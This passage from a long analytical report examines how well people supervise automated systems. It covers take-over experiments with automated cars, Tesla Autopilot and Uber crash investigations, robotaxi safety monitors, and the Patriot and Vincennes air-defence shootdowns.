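In interviews afterwards, the drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to avoid the object. Those who had avoided it said they had been unsure the car would act or had expected it not to. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the system, but so did some who avoided the object. These answers may partly be excuses, since drivers who had just hit an inflatable car had a reason to say they were relying on the automation. But the answers fit the video recordings of drivers who looked straight at the object and waited.

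This result is awkward for a test of human oversight. Unlike a screener who overlooks a weapon, these drivers had an obvious obstacle in front of them, and an eye-tracking camera would have rated them attentive. They failed to understand that dealing with the obstacle was their job.

Pipkorn then used the same event to test automated driving. After 30 minutes, the car gave a take-over request either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the object. The car in front moved aside about 15 or 6 seconds after the request, respectively. Another condition used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver.

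| System used for the previous 30 minutes | Request before the obstacle appeared | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving | None | 28% |
| Adaptive cruise control | None | None |
| Automated driving | About 15 s earlier | None |
| Automated driving | About 6 s earlier | None |

Drivers given the early request often began braking before the obstacle was visible. Those given the late request responded slightly later than the drivers with cruise control, but still in time.

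Pipkorn argues that a clear request makes drivers understand that they are responsible again. The cruise control result supports her, because those drivers had no warning either and all of them avoided the object. They had been steering themselves, so they had no reason to think the car would steer for them. In the automated condition, drivers had to switch off the system before they met the obstacle, which also made it clear that they were driving. However, the assisted drivers came from a separate experiment, so differences in the instructions or the participants could have contributed.

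The test track may have contributed to the assisted drivers' carelessness, since they knew they had a safety driver on board and nothing harder than a balloon to hit. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, because the other drivers were also on a track and avoided the same objects. The track may also understate the danger of trusting the car too much, since drivers had only thirty minutes to build that trust, compared with months of commuting.

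The take-over request is also a less practical remedy than the table suggests. To issue it, the car would need advance notice of a rubbish bag hidden behind another vehicle. It might receive such notice of road works by radio, but no similar broadcast exists for rubbish bags. Pipkorn concludes that cars should offer nothing more advanced than assisted driving until they can give drivers enough time to take over. Yet her drivers crashed only in the assisted driving condition, so her recommendation would leave drivers with the harder of the two jobs.

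### Looking at the road again

Pipkorn also tested the disguised Volvo on public roads around Gothenburg. Thirty people each drove for about an hour and received four requests to take over, each after five or six minutes of automated driving. There was no staged hazard. Drivers could do what they liked while the automation was on, and they were looking at the road when 38% of the requests came.

Every driver switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Under the United Nations rules that Pipkorn cites, a car may begin to stop by itself after 10 seconds at the earliest if the driver has not responded. Recordings of the drivers' eyes were less reassuring. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument panel, where the request was displayed. In about 5% of cases, they switched off the automation without having looked ahead. It took 15 seconds before they were watching the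 road as much as they did in manual driving.

So some drivers were in charge of a moving car for several seconds without paying normal attention to the road. An earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues found a similar delay. The simulators seem to have exaggerated the violent swerves but not the slow return of attention. Pipkorn warns that her result may depend on where the request appeared, since a message projected onto the windscreen might not make drivers look down.

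Drivers can be slow to respond on real roads too. In a test by Rydström and colleagues in congested San Francisco traffic, drivers with no previous training took much longer to take over than the practised drivers in Gothenburg. Practice may therefore affect take-over times more than whether the test is in a simulator or on a road. Most experiments let people practise beforehand, but someone who has just bought or hired a car may get her first take-over request without any practice.

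### Examining drivers who use automation

Licensing authorities may eventually have to decide what makes someone a competent user of automated driving. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put this question to eight professional assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, who train new driving examiners. The researchers simulated an ALKS, a form of Level 3 automation for motorways, that worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

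The assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition with a live view of the road and a dummy steering wheel. A professional driver in front drove the car. Over sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the assessors described their thoughts aloud while an experimenter issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent take-over requests.

They also took over 43 times without being asked, often because the car had left a large gap or was holding up other traffic. The standard experiment does not measure these decisions, because timing starts only when the car issues a takeover request. The number of unrequested takeovers depended heavily on the experimenter, since some let awkward situations develop for longer than others.

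Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the transcripts to derive several things an examiner could check. A candidate should look in the mirrors and blind spots as soon as a takeover request arrives, and try to work out the reason for it. She should also take over on her own initiative when the car fits badly into surrounding traffic, and confirm afterwards whether she or the car is driving. The last check addresses a problem seen in a 2025 on-road study by Kim and colleagues, in which drivers became confused about which mode the car was in after Level 3 automation had ended.

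These criteria are a sensible starting point, but they describe what experts think good oversight should be, and nobody has yet shown that drivers who meet them have fewer crashes. The assessors kept watching the road even though the system allowed them not to, which one of them attributed to professional habit. Another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Thinking aloud for a researcher may also have kept the assessors alert. The traffic was real, but the study was still a drill in the sense that their buttons did not control the car, so a slow response could not have caused an accident.

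Demand for such a test may take some time to develop. United Nations rules have allowed lane keeping systems to operate at up to 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment, provided they can change lanes during an emergency stop. But some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work. Assisted driving systems, which drivers must supervise more closely, are already on sale.

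An examiner would find it hard to test this kind of supervision. A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues consider too short to show whether a candidate can stay attentive through a long, monotonous drive, so they suggest leaving this to driver training. The people who hit the obstacle on Pipkorn's track had supervised a nearly faultless car for 30 minutes before the obstacle appeared, and a driving test would have ended by then.

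## Drivers and safety monitors in everyday traffic

Owners of cars with assisted driving supervise the system with no researcher beside them, often for years. Companies that develop self-driving cars also employ safety monitors, who sit in the driving seat and take over when the car makes a mistake. The most detailed records of how both groups supervise cars in real traffic come from crashes, which are very unrepresentative of their work.

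### Autopilot crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's assisted driving system, Autopilot, in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant.

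In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the Tesla hit something ahead of it that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

For 109 of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long a driver watching the road would have been able to see the hazard.

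| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54%. In the 135 crashes where investigators established how the driver responded, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

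A driver who brakes late may still have been watching the road. Some drivers on Pipkorn's test track looked straight at the obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it, and a record of their braking would look much like that of drivers who had looked away. The Autopilot drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, but NHTSA concluded that they were not sufficiently engaged in driving. It blamed a mismatch between these weak checks and Autopilot's wide abilities. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and switched its own steering off if they persisted, which may have discouraged them from taking part in the driving.

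Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation the following April, it opened another into whether the changes worked.

### What crash records leave out

If a driver sees a stopped lorry and brakes in time, nobody files a report. The 82% is therefore the share of late responses among cases that ended in a crash, not the share of hazards that Autopilot drivers miss. Very different drivers could produce the same figure.

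In this example, two groups of drivers each face 10,000 dangerous situations. The first group responds in time to 99% of them and the second to 90%. In both groups, 90% of late responses end in a crash. A few timely responses also end in a crash, more often in the second group, perhaps because its drivers use worse roads.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Late responses | 100 | 1,000 |
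| Crashes after a late response | 90 | 900 |
| Crashes after a timely response | 20 | 198 |
| Share of crashes with a late response | 82% | 82% |

Although the second group misses ten times as many hazards, an investigator with only the crash files would see the same percentages for both groups. The total number of crashes would differ, but to interpret that difference the investigator would need to know how many dangerous situations each group had met, or at least how many miles it had driven.

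Even the number of Autopilot crashes is uncertain. Tesla learns of crashes largely through signals that cars send when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can also block the signal. NHTSA therefore examined how individual crashes happened instead of simply comparing crash rates. Its review shows that attentive drivers could have prevented many of these crashes, but not how often Autopilot drivers are attentive.

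### Drivers who took over in time

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a study of ordinary driving by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a much more favourable conclusion. The researchers used cameras and vehicle data to record people driving Teslas. They examined 18,928 moments when Autopilot disengaged and found about 8,700 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash.

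The researchers wanted to measure "functional vigilance", which includes noticing danger and choosing sensibly when to let the car drive and when to take over. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell into an "other" category. The researchers recorded no slow responses or misses.

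The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. When an event never occurs in a sample, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true frequency at about three events per sample of that size, which here means one miss every 37,500 miles. At that rate, there would be nearly 27,000 misses in a billion miles, so a perfect record in this study is compatible with hundreds of crashes across Tesla's whole fleet. The true limit is probably higher, because the rule assumes independent events and these came from a limited group of drivers.

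The sampling method also favoured the drivers. The researchers started from disengagements, so they would have missed any hazard that a driver never noticed and the car got past with Autopilot still on. Because this sample leaves out some failures and crash files leave out nearly all successes, neither shows what share of hazards drivers catch.

Edward Niedermeyer, who discloses that he and Fridman were on bad terms, raises several further objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Some participants borrowed MIT's cars after the researchers checked their driving records and gave them more training than a normal buyer receives. Others owned their Teslas, and the researchers recruited them partly through online forums full of Tesla enthusiasts. Such enthusiasts may have wanted to make Autopilot look safe, and they knew a camera was filming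 them.

Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept drivers vigilant. Participants met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot, which frequently reminded them that they might have to take over. If this explains the result, drivers may watch a better system less carefully. According to the blog post *Important issue with Tesla's Autopilot* (2021), a later MIT analysis found that glances away from the road were longer on average among drivers using Autopilot than among people driving by hand. Drivers can take longer glances and still maintain good functional vigilance if they save them for easy stretches of road, but they have less time to respond when they misjudge the road.

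### The first month with assisted driving

The Drive quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have grown complacent. But experienced users probably drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience made no difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people from the day they start using the system.

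The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study ten people who drove a Volvo for a month with its assisted driving system, Pilot Assist. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which was corrected after the researchers found errors in how they had coded the video. Both ratios are imprecise because there were only ten drivers, and a ratio as high as 17 is easier to reach if hardly anyone let go of the wheel at first.

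The change does not always take weeks. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 people in three groups for four weeks. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased in the last two weeks. The third group did both often throughout and was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system.

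The researchers had chosen frequent highway drivers for the third group, and Pilot Assist works best on highways. They suggest that using the system so much in these conditions may have made drivers relax sooner. The cars had also received software updates between groups, so the researchers could not determine the reason.

A simple model of learning shows why a short drill is a poor substitute for this experience. Suppose a driver starts with no idea how often the car makes a serious error, and treats every possible error rate as equally likely. After *n* journeys without an error, the probability she should assign to an error on the next journey is

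1 / (*n* + 2)

Suppose a driver starts with no knowledge of how often her car's automated system makes errors. After n journeys without an error, her estimated chance of one on the next journey is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. This is 33% after one journey, 2.4% after 40 (roughly a month of commuting), and 0.2% after 500. Her growing trust is reasonable, but if she checks less and less, she may be completely unprepared for an error in the second year. A half-hour session tests her near the beginning of this process.

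Real drivers have other information, such as advertising and warnings in the manual, and some trust the car almost immediately. Several of Pipkorn's drivers relied on the car after 30 minutes. A short drill can therefore identify some people who trust too easily, but passing it doesn't show that a driver will still be attentive after a year.

Drivers also learn to satisfy the car's attention checks. In another study, 14 people who had never used assisted driving spent a month with a Tesla and drove just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car measured their attention only by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it showed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the journey.

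According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the drivers received 3,858 warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles increased by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. In the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road and did other things. Judged only by escalations, or by how quickly they answered the reminders, they would have seemed to be becoming better overseers. They had learned that nudging the wheel would stop the warning, which helps to explain how drivers could meet Tesla's requirements for attention and still drive into something they had five seconds to see.

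These month-long studies found that drivers' attention often declines with use of the system, but none measured how many hazards the drivers missed. Distraction makes a miss more likely. However, a driver who eats a sandwich on an empty road may put it down when traffic gets heavier, so the studies don't show how much the decline reduces safety.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera had filmed the safety monitor in the driving seat throughout the journey. This gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, unusually good evidence of what the monitor was doing. The NTSB reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

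The monitor had trained for this kind of emergency. Uber's programme lasted at least three weeks and included sessions on a closed course, where motorised dummies imitated pedestrians. Trainees learned to look out for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, then spent a week with a mentor at their home base, partly on public roads.

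By the night of the crash, the monitor had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. The award's criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it is weak evidence of how well she watched the road.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. The monitor spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account with a video service was streaming a television programme for the whole journey. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch where the car hit the pedestrian on its next lap.

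She had nevertheless responded promptly to a take-over request about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She would probably have passed a drill that measured only such responses. The system did not alert her to the pedestrian until a fifth of a second before impact.

| Time before impact | The car | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
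| About 6 s | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
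| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The monitor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber relied on the monitor to handle the kind of situation its software was worst at.

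NTSB estimated that an attentive monitor would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The longer estimate assumes that the monitor saw the pedestrian at about the moment the sensors did, and the shorter one that the pedestrian became visible to her only after the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. Both subtract the 2.1 seconds the car would have needed to stop. These estimates are cautious, because a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its initial speed. The last chance to brake therefore came about a second later than NTSB's estimates imply. The monitor looked up at around that moment, too late to recognise the danger and react.

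The NTSB called the safety monitor's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is consistent with her having driven the route 73 times, in a fleet that had covered it about 50,000 times. But she also deliberately broke the rules by streaming a programme, and one case is not enough to distinguish complacency from boredom or from a belief that nobody would check.

### One monitor and an unwatched camera

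Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made logging easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

The NTSB criticised the removal of the second monitor because that person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first of her duties. The remaining monitor occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She told investigators she had been using it just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction at that time. The added logging work therefore doesn't explain why she was looking down, although a colleague in the next seat might well have stopped her watching television.

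Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the monitors. Uber said its spot-checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 monitors who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It kept no count of the recordings it checked, so nobody can tell whether those 18 were a small minority. Investigators found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the monitor involved.

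The monitor's situation had changed much as an overseer's does when a drill ends. During training, a mentor coached her and had to approve her work. On the night of the crash, she was alone and had little reason to expect anyone to watch the video.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driving seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The camera should catch a monitor watching a phone, but it would not help if the monitor looks at a pedestrian and expects the car to stop.

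### Safety monitors in robotaxis

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a company with about 200 self-driving cars. Some of them carry paying passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. In every crash, the automated system was driving and a safety monitor was in the driver's seat.

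NHTSA is investigating the driving system and has made no finding about the monitors' attention, so the 16 events are not evidence of 16 lapses in supervision. According to Carrier Management (2026), Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events.

Avride recalled the software in August. In its notice, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride acknowledges that the cars could suddenly veer or merge into the next lane, leaving the monitor too little time to prevent a collision. Avride says it fixed this with updates between January and March 2026. It has since begun adding an alert for possible collisions during such manoeuvres to warn the monitor.

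If Avride is right about the timing, even a fully attentive monitor could not have prevented some of these crashes. The company has an interest in how the public sees its staff, but it also made its cars look bad by saying they swerved too suddenly for a person to correct. The explanation may not apply to cars that failed to slow for a stopped vehicle, where a monitor may have had more time to act. Neither document records where the monitors were looking or whether they tried to intervene, so their part in those crashes is unknown.

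NHTSA has data on many more crashes in which a highly automated vehicle had been driving itself at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) classified 1,493 of them, of which 1,437 involved cars and other light vehicles.

| Light vehicles | 2021, from July | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |
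| No safety monitor | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Monitor present, system on | 57% | 66% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Monitor had deliberately switched it off | 28% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Monitor present, system otherwise off | 11% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Espeland links the increase in driverless crashes to the growing mileage of automated vehicles and makes no claim about safety. The table can't show whether a monitor reduces the risk, because it doesn't include the miles driven with and without one.

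A crash does not always mean that the monitor failed to notice a problem. Judging from the percentages, a monitor was present in about 400 crashes and had deliberately switched the system off before impact in nearly 90 of them. Many of these monitors had presumably seen a problem. Leaving the system on was not necessarily a mistake. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and in crashes that involved reversing, the other vehicle hit the automated one about 95% of the time.

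For those two types of crash, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 10 of the 32 cases where the monitor had deliberately taken over, compared with 2 of the 49 where the system was still on. This may only mean that monitors take over when a collision already looks likely. Interventions can still go wrong, as in an earlier incident NTSB describes, when one of Uber's monitors steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

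### Interventions without a crash

Companies that test automated vehicles also file reports on disengagements, which cover many of the interventions that crash files omit. People initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Some intervened only out of caution. Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what had happened, so readers usually cannot tell whether the intervention was necessary.

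Older Californian data offer some evidence that paid monitors do not grow steadily more complacent. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* reports that as the automated systems accumulated miles between 2014 and 2019, they initiated fewer disengagements, while test drivers initiated slightly more. The researchers suggested that the drivers' confidence had stagnated or fallen, or that the drivers had come to understand the system's limits better. Unlike the Volvo drivers, these test drivers were paid to look for errors. However, the increase in interventions could also reflect more false alarms or harder test routes.

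Simulation can help to separate these possibilities. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* explains that the self-driving company Waymo replays such moments in a simulator to see what would have happened otherwise. With *p* as the prevalence of faults, *H* as the hit rate and *F* as the false alarm rate, the replays estimate the share of interventions that were necessary:

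*p* × *H* / [*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

This share can be high even if the monitor misses most faults, as long as she rarely intervenes without good reason. To estimate the hit rate, a company would also have to search its recordings for errors the monitor let pass, including those that ended harmlessly. Avride considered near misses and disengagements as well as crashes in its 2026 review, but its recall notice gives no figures for near misses or disengagements.

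## Air-defence and missile-warning crews in exercises and real operations

When a safety monitor takes over from a self-driving car unnecessarily, the worst result is usually a jolt. An air-defence crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat may kill everyone on board, and a crew that lets a real missile through may be killed itself. Crews spend far more time in exercises than under attack, so armed forces have to judge them mainly by how they perform in exercises.

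The best-documented failures involve two American systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot is a land-based system of radars and launchers that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies whatever the radar finds, and the crew has to notice when the classification is wrong. Aegis is a combat system for warships that can track hundreds of ships and aircraft at once. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, it tracked aircraft accurately but could not determine their type, so the crew had to do that themselves.

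### Approving a shot or vetoing it

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

| If the operator does nothing | Real threat | Friendly aircraft |
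|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic (approval) | The threat gets through | Nobody fires |
| Automatic (veto) | The system fires at the threat | The system fires at the aircraft |

An inattentive crew in semi-automatic mode endangers the people it is meant to protect, while in automatic mode it endangers friendly pilots. The two modes work the same way if the crew approves everything the software recommends. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

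Records from the two modes also carry different information. An approval shows at least that somebody pressed a button. If there is no veto, the operator may have checked the target and agreed, or may have been looking elsewhere.

Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot works much lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its software too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning it handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

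That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for an operator to manage each step of the response, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and he thinks the Army came out of the war with far too much faith in the automatic mode.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

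During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, examined both results.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

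According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley implies that Patriot units were already in automatic mode, so it is unclear whether this crew approved the shot or failed to veto it.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the software took for a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18.

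Under the standby arrangement, an order to get ready also served as approval to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair because the crews in both accidents followed their training. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board says how long the second crew had to act.

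The inquiries found many other causes. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should answer a coded radio query, did not respond. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment had seemed normal to the aircrew. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry also criticised the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, according to its summary, which was copied into the pilots' forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. Programmers had based the definition on missiles from around the world, and it was so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could fit it.

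The battery was also working alone. Vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal, so the crew had less outside information to check the software against. The Defense Science Board found that this isolation was a general problem. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share and match what they detected.

The rarity of enemy missiles made these problems worse. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries faced nine missiles. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those shootdowns made up 18% of their 11 engagements. If they had faced 1,000 missiles and made the same two mistakes, that share would have been 0.2%. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

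None of these figures measures how often crews catch the software's mistakes. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and an operator held fire. Accident files leave out those successes, as car crash records do.

### What rote drills taught the crews

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". There is little sign that either crew was failing to watch the screen, although vigilance is hard to sustain for that long. They responded promptly to what the software showed them, and the software was wrong. Their mistake is closer to that of Pipkorn's test-track drivers, who watched an obstacle approach and trusted the car to deal with it.

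Hawley blames training for much of this trust. Before the war, Patriot courses concentrated on getting crews certified for duty, and crews showed they were ready by carrying out a fixed procedure correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the courses for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking.

Such a drill does little to teach crews to question the software. If the software's classification is right every time, a crew that stops to question it loses time and gains nothing. The instructor can't tell from fast, accurate performance whether the crew checked the target. The British inquiry described similar training, in which crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and practised recognising threats in general more than recognising false alarms.

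Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode since well before the war and wrote a paper on the general problem in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control. These reports all examine the same two accidents. They are good evidence of what the training contained, but they can't show that better-trained crews would have held fire. A crew with one minute to decide, no outside information and no transponder signal might have fired anyway.

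More doubt also carries risks. Hawley accepts that operators who trust the software too little could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission to fire did. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

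The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley reports that the courses did not become much longer, and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

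The crew of the Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military flights. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system recorded the flight on tape. Rear Admiral Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew remembered in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

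| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending an ordinary civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, same code | An operator reported a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Told headquarters they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer said it might be an airliner |
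| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The captain held fire; some operators later recalled a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude began soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The captain turned the firing key; several operators recalled 7,000 to 8,000 ft |

The airliner climbed throughout and stayed inside its assigned air corridor. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that queried transponders did not follow it. He needed to move the query area by hand but left it over the airport for about 90 seconds.

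Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots was throwing books and loose equipment onto the floor. The aircraft's pilots did not answer repeated radio warnings, perhaps because they were busy with take-off and not listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

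Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had to approve the launch himself, but this requirement did not prevent the mistake. Fogarty thought Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data. But Rogers was watching the gunboats and depended on what his crew told him. His adviser on air threats had the altitude on a small display and did not check it. Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a system that was wrong, Rogers believed his colleagues when the system's data was correct.

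### The expected scenario

Fogarty could not reconcile the reported descent with the tapes, so he consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, his report suggests "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. The officer who gave most of the altitude reports had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and, under stress, may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to match an attack. Prominent hypothesis bias, which Shirley and Smidts describe in simulator crews, is a milder form of the same error.

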